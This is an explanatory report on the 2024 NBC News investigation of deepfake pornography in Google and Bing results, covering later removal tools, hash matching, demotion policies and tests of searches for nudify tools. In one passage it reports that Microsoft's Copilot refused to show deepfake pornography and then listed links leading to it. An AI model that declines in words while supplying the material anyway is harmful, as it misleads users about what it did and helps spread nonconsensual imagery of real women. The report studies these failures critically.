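# The January 2024 NBC News investigation of deepfake pornography in Google and Bing search results

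## What did NBC News test, and what did it find?

On 11 January 2024, NBC News published an investigation by its reporter Kat Tenbarge into how readily Google and Microsoft's Bing led people to sexual deepfakes of famous women. NBC News searched both engines for 36 such women by name, along with the word "deepfakes". The top results included fake sexual images or links to fake sexual videos for 34 of the women on Google and 35 on Bing, according to *Google and Bing Put AI Deepfake Porn at Top of Some Search*, an article on the photography news site PetaPixel.

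A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The deepfakes discussed here are sexual, and are usually face swaps, in which software puts a woman's face on the body of a performer in existing pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) traces the word to 2017, when journalists found a Reddit forum with more than 90,000 subscribers who were doing this to celebrities. Sexual deepfakes are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or fake, made or shared without that person's consent.

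By the time of the test, users had uploaded at least 244,625 deepfake porn videos to 35 websites over seven years, according to an anonymous researcher's analysis in WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023). They uploaded about 113,000 of those in the first nine months of 2023.

### How a page gets into search results, and out of them

The videos are on other people's websites, and a search engine finds them the same way it finds everything else. Google describes this process in three stages in its guide for site owners. First, a program called a crawler follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads their text, images and videos. Google then analyses this material and stores it in a catalogue called the index. When somebody types a query, ranking software selects matching pages from the index and orders them. The process is automatic, so a deepfake page can reach the top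 of the results without anyone at the company having looked at it.

Bing's ranking criteria are important for interpreting the NBC News result. The March 2025 version of Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* puts relevance, or how closely a page matches the intent behind the query, first among the ranking factors. Quality and credibility come second, and users' clicks also count. When a user clearly intends to reach specific information, Bing's stated policy is to provide it even if the sources are less credible. Otherwise, the policy is to assume that the user wants authoritative pages.

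Adding "deepfakes" to an actress's name is a signal of that kind. A page with her name on a site devoted to deepfakes matches the whole query, and WIRED noted that many of these sites have "deepfakes" or a variant in their names. Google treats the words in a site's address as one ranking factor among many, though it also describes a system that keeps sites from gaining too much from them. This overlap probably explains a good part of what NBC News found.

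A search company can make a page harder to find by demoting or delisting it. Demotion ranks a page or a whole site lower but keeps it in the results. According to Google's ranking guide, once the company has removed a significant number of a site's pages after complaints, it can demote the rest of that site's pages, and it "may" do this to sites that draw many removals of explicit nonconsensual fakes. Delisting removes a page or image from the results, either entirely or only for certain searches. Under the European "right to be forgotten", for example, Google delists pages from searches for a person's name, but those pages can still appear in other searches.

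Neither measure removes the original. Whoever runs the website controls whether it is deleted there, and Microsoft tells victims that they will have to contact the site's owner for that. When one search company delists a page, other search companies don't have to do the same. In the Google announcement *New privacy tools to help you stay safe and in control online*, Romain (2023) points out that removing content from Google Search leaves it on the web and in other search engines.

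SafeSearch, the setting that filters or blurs explicit results, changes what one user sees without changing the ranking. Google offers three options: "Filter" blocks all explicit results, "Blur" obscures explicit images, and "Off" shows everything. Romain announced Blur as the new default in August 2023, five months before the NBC News report, and Google notes that explicit text and links can still appear under it if they are relevant to the search. Bing's default, Moderate, removes explicit images and videos but not text, according to Microsoft's *Blocking explicit content with SafeSearch*. Both filters sort material by whether it is explicit, regardless of whether the woman pictured agreed to it.

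### The 36 searches and the general ones

NBC News switched these filters off on both engines and then ran the 36 combinations. The figures of 34 and 35 are the numbers of searches, each for one woman's name, whose top results contained deepfake images or links to deepfake videos. Some of the coverage confused searches with links. The technology site Neowin, for example, wrote that Google had returned 34 "such top-ranked results". MediaPost's *Google, Bing Under Fire For Serving AI Deepfake Porn In Some Search* (2024) reports the number of searches and gives the same figures as PetaPixel. The one-name difference between Google and Bing is far too small to rank one engine below the other.

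PetaPixel reports that more than half of the top results led to one popular deepfake website or a competitor. This may be the investigation's most useful finding for anyone considering remedies, because demoting or delisting a couple of sites would have changed most of the results NBC News found, at least until other sites moved up. Neowin suggested this as a first step.

NBC News reported similar problems on DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, but gave no count. The DuckDuckGo results add little independent evidence because, according to a company spokesperson, the search engine's links and images come mainly from Bing.

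NBC News also searched for general phrases for the genre, without any woman's name. According to PetaPixel, the first six Google results for one such phrase included links to several apps and programs for creating and viewing nonconsensual deepfakes. Bing returned dozens of tools and websites before the first article about the harm they do. Bing's top image results also included fake nudes of former teen television actors. Based on a reverse image search by NBC News, some appeared to use photographs of the actors' faces taken before they turned 18. Copilot, the AI assistant Microsoft had built into Bing, refused to show deepfake pornography and called deepfakes unethical, but then listed links that led to the material, according to Windows Central's *Google and Bing under fire for promoting nonconsensual deepfake porn*.

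Windows Central's opening summary combines the two sets of searches, putting women's names, the word "deepfake" and the general phrases in one list. A reader could conclude that searching for a name alone was enough to bring up deepfakes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has an incident record titled *Search Engines Promote Non-Consensual AI Deepfake Porn*. Its AI-generated summary says that the engines frequently promote deepfakes of female celebrities, without mentioning the search terms used.

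The name searches measured how easy it was to find existing fakes of a particular famous woman, and the 94% and 97% figures apply only to those searches. The general searches concerned how easy it was to find ways to make new fakes, which can target a classmate or colleague who doesn't appear in any search results.

### What the design leaves open

NBC News searched for deepfakes in all 36 queries, so its test does not show what came up for an actress's name alone, which is how most people would search for her. Until December 2023, Google's ranking guide described automatic protections meant to keep nonconsensual explicit images from ranking highly when a query involved a name. Google then removed that sentence and added a link to a new help page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How It Handles Non-Consensual Explicit Imagery In Spam Policies* (2023). The old wording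 referred to "explicit personal images" and did not say whether fakes counted. If they did, the protection failed when "deepfakes" was added to the name, though it may still have worked for the name alone.

People disagree about how much this limitation excuses the search engines. Google told NBC News that it designs its ranking to avoid shocking people with explicit content "that they aren't looking for", and by that standard a user who types "deepfakes" has little to complain of. But that standard covers only the person searching, and the woman in the video is no better off if the viewer meant to find it.

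People might also type such a two- or three-word query for different reasons. A student might be researching the subject, and an actress might want to know what is online about her. Microsoft says that Bing tries to return results for all the possible intents behind a query, and news coverage of deepfakes would have served several of them.

NBC News turned the filters off, but this is a weaker objection to its test than it first appears, because the filters would have hidden or blurred the images and left many of the links in place. Neowin tried the same kind of query with the default settings and found that Bing showed no explicit images but still linked to websites with the material and to tools for making it. Google blurred the images, but a click cleared them. Neowin's check was quick and didn't count results, though it agrees with how the two companies describe their settings. Neowin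 also remarked that a person who wants this material will probably switch the filter off.

The choice of names limits the result more. NBC News picked popular celebrities, who are the most likely to have many fakes in circulation, so the 94% figure can't be generalized to all actresses, let alone to private individuals. Even if the 36 names had been drawn at random from a larger list of famous women, 34 hits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 98% for the true share on that list. The finding is solid enough for the women in the sample. It shows that this happened with nearly every famous name the reporters tried, which may be enough to support a charge against a search engine.

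The test also recorded results at only one point in time. Search results change as sites come and go and as companies adjust their ranking, and Google began changing its treatment of these queries within months. Google says that results can also vary with a user's location, language and device, but location seems not to have mattered much. The researcher behind the WIRED analysis tested Google searches as they would appear in seven countries, including Germany, Japan, Brazil and South Africa, and deepfake websites were prominent in every one.

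### Kristof's check and the traffic figures

Two months after the investigation, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof ran a much smaller test and described it in a column that The Salt Lake Tribune printed as *The online degradation of women and girls*. Seven of the top ten video results from his one Google search were explicit sex videos involving female celebrities. The same search terms returned ten such videos in Bing's top ten and none in Yahoo's.

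Kristof took the Yahoo result as proof that Google and Bing had a choice. The result suggests this, but it rests on a single query, and the column gives neither the search terms nor the filter settings, so a stricter default at Yahoo could account for some or all of the gap. Kristof's figure of seven out of ten is the share of one results page that such videos took up, whereas NBC News's 34 out of 36 is the share of names for which any turned up near the top. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether things had improved or worsened since January.

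Neither test shows whether people used search engines to reach these sites. Bloomberg found in 2023 that Google Search was the top source of traffic to websites hosting deepfakes. Williams (2024), in *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously*, repeats this finding, calling Google the "single largest driver" of the traffic, which gives its rank but not its share. A later Bloomberg report, which ran in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search*, gives the share for MrDeepFakes, then among the largest deepfake sites and closed since May 2025. Google accounted for 44% of the site's 4 million desktop visits in mid-2023, or about 1.8 million, according to data from the web analytics company Similarweb.

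The WIRED analysis, which also used Similarweb data, estimated that 50 to 80 percent of visitors to the sites it studied arrived through search. That range covers all search engines and many websites, so it is consistent with the Bloomberg figure.

Traffic data are also incomplete, because they record that a visitor came from Google but usually not what the visitor typed. Someone who already knew a site and searched for its name counts the same as someone who searched for an actress's name and discovered the site that way. Ranking matters a great deal for the second visitor but hardly at all for the first, who would have found another way to the site. The Bloomberg figure is therefore an upper bound on how many of those desktop visits Google could have prevented by ranking the site lower, and the true number was probably well below it.

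## What did Google and Microsoft say, and what did they change?

Google answered NBC News with a statement that PetaPixel quotes at length. The company defended its ranking as a guard against unwanted explicit content and said that, like any search engine, it indexes what exists on the web. It also said it was building "more expansive safeguards", mainly so that known victims would no longer have to request removals one by one. The point about indexing doesn't address NBC News's complaint, which was about what came first in the results, an order that Google decides.

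Microsoft did not reply, and NBC News could not find any Bing rules on AI-generated content. DuckDuckGo replied that its results came mainly from Bing.

### The removal forms

Both companies already took removal requests. Google had accepted them for fake explicit images "for many years", according to *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* (Higham, 2024), which announced the company's main changes. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* describes Bing's form, which asks for the addresses of the image and the page it is on, and for confirmation that the person shown did not consent. If a reviewer agrees that the image breaks the rules, Microsoft removes the link from Bing worldwide, whether the image is real or fake.

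Critics objected that these forms leave the work to victims. A woman has to search for the images, look at them and copy their addresses, which Neowin noted can harm her further. She may also have to do this many times. Gail Kent, who handles government affairs for Google's search business, told the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024 that 90% of the intimate images people report to Google have duplicates, usually about 30 (hearing transcript, *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse*, 2024). Some women tried copyright law instead. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, cites a WIRED count of over 13,000 copyright complaints covering almost 30,000 addresses on a dozen deepfake sites.

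The companies say they review each report because people misuse the forms. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, told the same hearing that 50% to 60% of what users report gives Microsoft nothing to act on. Some of it comes from bots trying to suppress pictures of real events. That is a fair reason to check reports, but the figure seems to cover reports of every kind, and neither company had one for intimate images alone. Bing can't suspend a search result during a review, so the image stays in the results. Gregoire said Microsoft aims to finish within hours. Kent would say only that Google was "definitely quicker than a week".

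### Google's changes of July 2024

On 31 July 2024, Google announced changes to its removal process and its ranking. When Google approves a removal request, it now also tries to filter explicit results from similar searches. For example, if Jane Doe reports a fake that came up when she searched for news about herself, the filtering is also meant to cover searches for explicit images of her. This is why the request form asks which search terms brought up the image.

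Because this filter works on the query, it can also hide fakes that nobody has reported, including ones made later. It is probably the most useful of the July changes for a private person. Google's head of government affairs was more cautious when he wrote to a bipartisan group of US senators that October, saying that the company "may" filter such queries and that its automated systems cannot catch every explicit result (Isakowitz, 2024).

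Google also said that when it removes a fake, it now looks for duplicates and removes them. It had told NBC News in January that it already did this for flagged images. Higham describes this protection as new for fakes, though it had worked for other nonconsensual images, so the January claim was probably true only of real images.

The ranking changes apply even if the person searched for hasn't requested them. When a query names someone and seeks fakes of them, Google now aims to show news articles and other non-explicit pages, if there are any. Higham says the year's updates had already cut exposure to explicit images on such queries by more than 70%. Nicholas Kristof had argued for something similar in his March column in The Salt Lake Tribune, pointing out that Google doesn't give instructions to people who ask how to kill themselves. The weakness of Google's approach is that suitable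 pages may not exist. Journalists have written plenty about deepfakes of famous actresses, but Google may have no such article to put first when someone searches for a student's name.

Google also began demoting sites from which it had removed many explicit fakes. Those removals depend on victims' requests, so a new site isn't demoted until victims have had many fakes removed from it. NBC Connecticut's *Google announces steps to combat nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes*, a republished NBC News report, notes that Google was not scanning for new deepfakes and would remove only those that victims flagged.

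Kent told MPs that Google's policies already went further than they would have to if the material were illegal. Later in the hearing, Kent said that Google ranked the material lower instead of removing it because it was not illegal. Samantha Niblett, an MP on the committee, pointed out that the two statements didn't fit together. They can both be true if the first is about people who have filed a request. Google removes those people's images, looks for copies and filters similar searches, but for everyone else it was only ranking the material lower.

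### Telling a fake from a film scene

Google's main technical reason for not going further is that an actor's real nude scene and a deepfake of the same actor can look alike. Higham calls telling them apart a challenge for search engines. Microsoft told the committee more broadly in April 2025 that, without information about consent, nonconsensual images may be indistinguishable from other adult content. Software can judge whether a picture is explicit, but it can't tell from the picture whether the woman agreed to its publication. Kent contrasted this with child sexual abuse material, where consent is not a question.

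This argument is good for single images but much weaker for a website that advertises its contents as deepfakes of named celebrities, since the site itself supplies most of the missing information. NCOSE says it had asked Google since 2021 to remove specific deepfake sites from its results entirely, and it cites Google's action against "slander sites" that year as a precedent. Google could have delisted the sites behind most of the NBC News results without classifying millions of pictures. It chose to demote them instead, and the difficulty of recognizing consent doesn't fully explain that choice.

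### How hash matching works

Microsoft's main change was to start using hashes from StopNCII, a service of the UK charity SWGfL. A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from an image, which companies use to recognize copies without sharing the image. StopNCII lets adults create hashes of their intimate images and passes the hashes to participating companies.

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can save it on her phone and go to the service's website, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. There she confirms that she is the person in the image, that she is an adult and was one when it was taken, and that she still has a copy. Software then computes the image's hash on her phone. A very simple version might shrink the picture to a four-by-four grid and write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others. Read row by row, the result might be 0110 1110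 0111 0010, and only this string leaves the phone.

StopNCII passes the string to Microsoft, which computes hashes for the pictures in Bing's image index. A deepfake site has posted a smaller, more compressed copy of the picture, and its hash is 0110 1110 0111 0011. The two strings differ in one of 16 places. If the system accepts up to two differences, it reports a match even though the files are not identical. Under StopNCII's usual procedure, the match then goes to moderation, and the company removes the picture if it breaks the company's policy, according to SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org*. A removed picture no longer appears in Bing's image results but stays on the deepfake site.

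If someone flips the picture from left to right, its hash becomes 0110 0111 1110 0100, which differs from the original in six places, so this simple system misses it. Accepting six differences would catch the flipped copy but would also produce many false matches with unrelated pictures. StopNCII's image hashes, made with tools called PhotoDNA and PDQ, are far more refined, but their tolerance also has limits. Isakowitz told the senators that people modify images to evade matching, and that Google's hashing may miss near-duplicates.

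Videos are harder to match. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, told the Women and Equalities Committee that changing one pixel of a video produces a different StopNCII hash. This is a serious gap for deepfakes, many of which are videos. SWGfL advises victims to hash every version they have.

StopNCII accepts hashes of both fake and genuine images, but each hash covers only one picture, so a new fake of the same woman is also not matched. The method works best when the victim has the image before anyone posts it, for example when a blackmailer is threatening to publish it. The woman in a deepfake may not know that it exists until it is online, and an actress with hundreds of fakes in circulation would have to find and hash each one.

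### Bing's pilot

Microsoft announced the Bing pilot on 5 September 2024, conceding that "user reporting alone may not scale effectively". The pilot was already running, and Microsoft had taken action on 268,899 images by the end of August. In a letter to the same group of senators on 16 September, Microsoft (2024) repeated the number and specified that the pilot covered Bing's image search index, so the pilot did nothing about links to deepfake websites in the ordinary results. In November, Gregoire put the total at over 350,000 images in six months.

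These numbers look odd beside StopNCII's own. Wright told the same hearing that people had created more than 970,000 hashes in almost three years, but that the service had recorded only about 22,000 cases in which it had worked. One likely reason is that a single hash can match copies at many addresses in a search index. Wright's count also depends on companies reporting confirmed matches to the service, and Microsoft was still working out what information to send. Microsoft did not say how many of the 350,000 images were deepfakes, so the total doesn't show how much the pilot did about the problem NBC News had found.

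Microsoft was vaguer about ranking. In its September announcement, it mentioned demoting low-quality content and raising authoritative sources, which it had already claimed Bing did. When Niblett said that Bing's top three results for a general phrase for deepfake pornography were deepfake websites, Gregoire replied that the company meant to show news and sources of help for that query and "should get it right". When the committee wrote to Microsoft about Bing again in April 2025, the company answered that it was taking further steps, including marking sites that drew repeated reports. That step resembles the site demotion Google had announced nine months earlier.

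### Google and StopNCII

Google took longer to join. It told MPs in April 2024 that it had "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database", according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Williams reports that former employees told WIRED that Google's managers had repeatedly refused to use the service.

At the November hearing, Kent explained that a hash comes without context. Google's own form collects search terms and page addresses, which the company uses to filter similar searches and demote sites, and a hash includes neither. A hash also doesn't show whether the picture is intimate. Gregoire said that Microsoft had dealt with that problem by trusting SWGfL and treating each hash as a victim's report. Hashes could not replace Google's form, for the reasons Kent gave, but Google could have used both. Connecting to StopNCII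 may have been harder for Google than for other companies. Wright said that the subscription site OnlyFans had needed only 80 hours to do it, but OnlyFans doesn't have to search an index of the whole web.

Google announced a partnership on 17 September 2025. Hunt (2025) wrote in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that the company would begin using hashes "over the next few months" to find and remove images proactively. Adam Dodge, founder of the advocacy group End Technology-Enabled Abuse, called this a step in the right direction but told Bloomberg that victims would still have to report images themselves.

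It is unclear whether Google has begun the matching. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) described Google's next changes that February but did not mention StopNCII. SWGfL lists a company as a partner only once it is using the hashes, so Google's appearance on that list would confirm that the matching has begun.

Wong described a simpler request form. A person now clicks the three dots on an image in the results, chooses to remove it and selects "It shows a sexual image of me". The form accepts several images at once, and the person can opt in to filtering on similar searches and follow all their requests on one page. Google had accepted several web addresses on one form since at least October 2024, so the main improvement is that people can select images directly from the results, though they still have to find them.

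In May 2026, Microsoft extended its use of StopNCII hashes to the free version of Teams, the file storage service OneDrive and the gaming service Xbox. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* also announces a clearer reporting form with separate options for real and AI-generated images. The company timed the post to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law on non-consensual intimate images. The expansion changed little for people searching on Bing. Microsoft still described Bing's use of the hashes as a pilot, 20 months after announcing it.

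### Did the investigation cause the changes?

Google had started on some of these changes before NBC News published its story. Isakowitz dates Google's clarification of how it treats sites with a high proportion of nonconsensual images to December 2023, the month before the story. Google also told NBC News that it was already building new safeguards. It had an obvious reason to say so when facing a damaging story, but the promise in its reply to spare victims one-by-one requests closely matches what it announced in July, so the plan probably existed by January.

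The companies soon faced other pressure. Later in January, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the platform temporarily blocked searches for her. A parliamentary inquiry opened in Britain on 28 March, and Google and Microsoft had both answered its first letters by 17 April, according to the correspondence listed in UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024). In June, Senator Dick Durbin, chair of the Judiciary Committee, asked Google's chief executive in a letter what the company planned to do about deepfakes. About three weeks before the July announcement, WIRED published its report on the measures Google had declined. The week before the announcement, the Senate passed Durbin's bill to let victims sue.

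The July date is misleading, because Google had already been lowering deepfake sites in its search rankings for months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report from May in which a Google spokesperson confirmed this. Bloomberg also reported that US search traffic to the two largest sites had been falling since April. The gap after the NBC News story was therefore about three months, and later events, including Durbin's letter, can't have been the original cause. The Swift scandal or the British inquiry still could have been.

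The NBC News investigation was probably one of several influences on Google, and it may have affected the company's priorities more than its plans. The best evidence of its influence is that Google's new ranking puts news first for searches like the 36 that NBC News tested. But these are also the most obvious searches to test, and WIRED had reported in 2023 that deepfake sites were prominent in Google results. Higham credits experts and victims and doesn't mention any news story. NBC News had good reason to claim credit, but its own report on the July changes says they followed pressure from lawmakers and mentions its earlier findings only as background.

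The evidence that the investigation influenced Microsoft is weaker. The company never answered NBC News, and it attributed the Bing pilot to concerns from victims, experts and others. It had given StopNCII a new version of PhotoDNA in March 2024, two months after the story, but by then it also faced a scandal over the use of a Microsoft image generator to make the Swift deepfakes.

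## Have the changes worked?

Google has published one number as evidence that its changes worked. Higham reported that the updates had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% on searches for fakes of a named person.

Higham did not define "exposure" or say how Google measured it. If Google counts the images that appear on people's screens, moving a fake from the top row to the bottom of a long page would lower the number a lot, though anyone who scrolled down could still find it. Higham also gave no baseline. Searches for deepfakes presumably jumped in late January 2024, when the Taylor Swift images were spreading, so if Google used that week as the baseline, exposure would have fallen by July even if Google had done nothing.

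Google's 70% figure covers only images, whereas NBC News also counted links to videos. NBC News counted a name if any deepfakes appeared near the top of the results, which is a much harder standard for Google to meet. If Google had shown ten fake images for each of the 34 women whose names brought any up, a 70% cut would still leave three for each woman. Google's claim could therefore be accurate even if the NBC News result remained 34 out of 36.

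Google reports in more detail on YouTube than on Search. Isakowitz told the senators that in the second quarter of 2024, 9 to 11 of every 10,000 YouTube views were of videos that broke the rules, a rate the company has tracked since 2017 and publishes quarterly. His letter gives no such rate for Search and doesn't repeat the 70% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement lasted.

Around the time of the July announcement, WIRED checked a Google search for fake nudes of one famous actress. A few weeks earlier, the search had returned at least seven prominent results that claimed to show them. Those results were now gone, and news articles had moved up. This matches what Google had said would happen, but WIRED checked only one search, and a famous actress is the easiest case.

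Neither the 70% figure nor WIRED's check covers searches for a name alone. Toma's *First harassed by a deepfake then by porn links dominating search results* describes a woman from Assam, India, who had already been the target of a deepfake. When people searched Google for just her name, without "deepfakes", the top results were consistently clickbait links offering pornographic videos. One case can't show how common this is.

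### Traffic to MrDeepFakes

Outside estimates of traffic also suggest an improvement in 2024, though a smaller one. According to Similarweb data reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Search Engine Roundtable, US desktop visits to MrDeepFakes from search engines in the first ten days of May were 21% below the average for the previous six months, and search visits to the second most popular deepfake site were down 25%.

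The data cover all search engines, and Google handles 80% to 90% of queries by some estimates. If Google also supplied that share of the search visits to MrDeepFakes, and visits from other engines held steady, visits from Google fell by about 23% to 26%. This is compatible with the 70% figure, because some visitors had searched for the site by name, which demotion would hardly affect, and because Google made further changes between May and July. But ten days is a short period, and the Swift scandal may have inflated the six-month average.

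*Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (The Star, 2024) reported that the sites still appeared in Google's results after the demotion and that some victims' advocates called the change too little, too late. Data from Semrush, another analytics company, showed that the visibility of MrDeepFakes on Google fell 11% from April to May. After the July announcement, Search Engine Roundtable cited a Semrush chart in *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* and concluded that the changes seemed to be working for the one site charted.

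In June 2024, MrDeepFakes still got 60% of its traffic from organic (unpaid) search results, according to a newsletter by Alexios Mantzarlis that the publication Indicator carries. Search was therefore still the site's main source of visitors after Google had begun demoting it. The figure is compatible with the decline in May, because a considerable fall in search visits may lower their share of traffic only slightly. If a site had 65 visits from search and 35 from elsewhere, a 21% cut in search visits would leave about 51, or 59% of the new total.

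MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. Its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). Nothing in their notice suggests that search engines contributed to the closure.

The site's absence from search results today is therefore not evidence that demotion worked. Its closure also makes it harder to compare current results with those from January 2024. With the largest deepfake site gone, the same 36 searches might return fewer fakes even if Google and Bing had not changed their ranking rules, unless other sites had taken its place.

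### One search, 20 months apart

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 36-name test. The closest substitute is a search without any woman's name that the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar ran twice and described in *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* ("Less visible, still searchable", 2025). It ran the first search on 1 February 2024, three weeks after the NBC News story, and the second on 10 October 2025. Both times, the researchers typed a common phrase for deepfake pornography into three search engines and counted how many of the first 100 results advertised sexual deepfakes or tools for making them. NBC News had used the same phrase, according to NBC Chicago.

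| Search engine | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 92 | 0 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 | 0 |
| Google | 26 | 33 |

Google's count rose slightly, but the offending results were much further down the list in 2025, which is the effect demotion should have. Few people read a hundred results, so the lower positions probably matter more than the seven extra links. But someone determined to find the material still could, so Digitalt Ansvar wants search engines to delist such sites.

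Bing's drop from 92 to 0 is the largest improvement in any of the outside tests, and it seems to have come late. In April 2025, 15 months after the NBC News report, Microsoft was still telling MPs that it recognized the concern about highly ranked Bing results that claimed to be deepfake pornography of women in the public eye. The Danish test can't show whether Microsoft fixed the problem between April and October or fixed only the results for the general phrase and not those for women's names.

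SafeSearch filtering could also explain a zero. The researchers don't give their SafeSearch settings, and Microsoft told the MPs that Bing's default setting removes adult content from general search results, though its help page mentions only images and videos. The researchers say they repeated their 2024 study, so they probably didn't change the settings, but they may not have controlled for a change in what the same setting filtered. DuckDuckGo's zero is weak confirmation because DuckDuckGo relies on Bing.

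Most of the websites survived. Of the ten sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes that appeared in the results in February 2024, seven appeared again in October 2025. The dedicated sites in the new results got between 43% and 83% of their visitors through search in September 2025, according to Similarweb. WIRED's estimate for 2023 was 50% to 80%. The two ranges cover different sites, and the Danish researchers found theirs through a search engine, so their sample favors sites that do well in search. Even so, the similarity is a reason to doubt that these sites can now do without search engines.

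### The advertising ban

Search results also include ads, and in May 2024 Google announced a ban on advertising deepfake services. The version for Shopping ads, Google's *Policy update* (2024), prohibits promoting services that generate, distribute or store synthetic sexual content. It also prohibits ads that compare these services or promote instructions for making such content.

Advertisers soon got around the ban. In early August, Mantzarlis reported in Indicator that nine searches related to undressing people with AI had triggered 15 ads in about a week. The ads led to ten apps or websites, many of which offered several kinds of image and text generation, making them harder to catch. One company appeared to have run hundreds of Google ads, most of them for legitimate uses and a couple for undressing people.

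Google told reporters that it had permanently suspended an advertiser from all its advertising platforms over one of the ads, according to 404 Media's *Google Search Includes Paid Promotion of “Nudify” Apps*. Mantzarlis attributed the breaches to mistakes by Google's software or staff and didn't think the company was making much money from them.

Paid results now seem to bring these websites very few visitors. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse, analyzed traffic to the ten most visited nudify sites. The sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, of which only 1,406 were categorized as "Paid". ISD separately counted 4.39 million visits from banners and other display ads. There is no matching figure for paid visits from before May 2024, so the low number may not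 be a result of the ban.

### Searches for nudify tools

The unpaid results are a bigger problem, and Google's July 2024 changes did little about them. Google demotes sites based on removals, but as Mantzarlis pointed out, nudify tools typically don't host the pictures their users make, so victims have nothing on those sites to report. Microsoft told MPs in April 2025 that it was demoting sites marketed as tools for creating deepfake pornography.

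Most of the recent tests concern these tools, so they are closer to NBC News's general searches and don't repeat its 36 searches for fakes of named women.

Deepfake tools were still easy to find in November 2024. *UK search engines are now promoting tutorials on how to create deepfake* (Amoakuh, 2024) reports that the women's magazine Glamour found tutorials and explicit AI software through Google, Bing and Yahoo.

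Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, ran a more systematic test for ISD. They searched the same three engines for three terms associated with the tools, using a new Chrome browser account in the UK. They checked the first 20 results for any of 31 tools they had already identified, or for forums linking directly to them. All nine searches returned at least one such tool or forum. 404 Media notes that these results were unpaid.

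Bing did worst. Its first result was a tool for all three terms, and for one term every result led to a tool. Google and Yahoo each put a tool first at least once. Puglielli and Craanen based their list on traffic data for May 2025, so they probably ran the searches after Microsoft had told MPs about its demotions, which had little visible effect on these three terms.

Puglielli and Craanen chose the terms partly from the tools' own web addresses, and 13 of the 31 addresses contained the same word. This made the tools likely to rank well, much as using "deepfakes" did in the NBC News test. But the terms are also common in news reports, so they are a reasonable guess at what people type.

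*A year on* (Lai, 2025) describes a test that the UK child-safety organization Internet Matters ran in November 2025. The researchers left the search filters on their blurred or moderate settings and turned on parental controls for the broadband connection, so their conditions were stricter than NBC News's. They searched for three phrases and counted the nudify sites on the first page of results, excluding ads.

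| Phrase | Google | Bing | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Third | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 7 |

The results differed even though the three phrases mean almost the same thing. For the first phrase, the engines returned articles about the tools. The companies may have adjusted their results for that wording, or journalists may have used it more often, giving the engines more articles to show. Either way, a person who gets no tools from one phrase can change a word and try again. The table also helps to explain why Bing had no offending results in the Danish test but put tools first in Puglielli and Craanen's.

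The test results also differ on which engine is worst. Bing did worst in Puglielli and Craanen's searches, but Google returned far more nudify sites than Bing for the third phrase in Lai's table. Each test used only three phrases, which is too few to settle the question.

Many results lead to the tools indirectly. *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025), a Dutch report by Offlimits, found that Google's first results for one term included websites that review and promote nudify tools. ISD found the same kind of page in 2026, when it searched Google, Bing and Yahoo with a string of eleven phrases joined by "OR". All three engines returned links to nudify apps on the first page. The top results included articles recommending particular tools or bots on the messaging service Telegram, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. ISD gave no counts, and few people would type such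 a long query. But the articles are a difficulty for the companies, because demoting the tools' own websites does not demote the articles.

ISD also asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudify apps. All six refused, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, although both companies' search engines put this information on the first page of results. Unlike in the NBC News test, Copilot didn't go on to list links.

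Google has also cleared the results of such searches in its app store. ISD found nudify apps there and in Apple's store in March 2026, but the same terms returned none in June. An app store is easier to clean up than web search because Google reviews apps before publishing them, which it can't do with web pages. Still, the companies could act on a few dozen well-known sites without reviewing the whole web.

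### How visitors reach nudify sites

ISD found that organic search accounted for 25% of the 161 million visits to the ten leading sites over three months. That is 40.3 million visits, or almost 450,000 a day. Just over half of all visits were direct, which usually means that someone typed the address or used a bookmark, and another 16% came from links on other websites. These figures are Similarweb's modeled estimates, which ISD treats as a guide to scale rather than exact counts.

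The 25% could be too high as a measure of how much search results matter because, like the figures for MrDeepFakes, it includes people who searched for a site by name. It could also be too low. Someone who uses Google to find an article recommending a tool, then clicks the article's link to it, counts as a visitor from the article's website. Someone who discovers a tool through Bing and bookmarks it counts as a search visitor once and as a direct visitor after that.

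Nudify sites seem to depend less on search than MrDeepFakes, which got 60% of its traffic from it. Delisting the ten sites would therefore not affect most of their current traffic, at least at first. It would probably do more to reduce the number of new users, who don't yet know the sites' addresses.

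## What do law and regulators ask of search engines?

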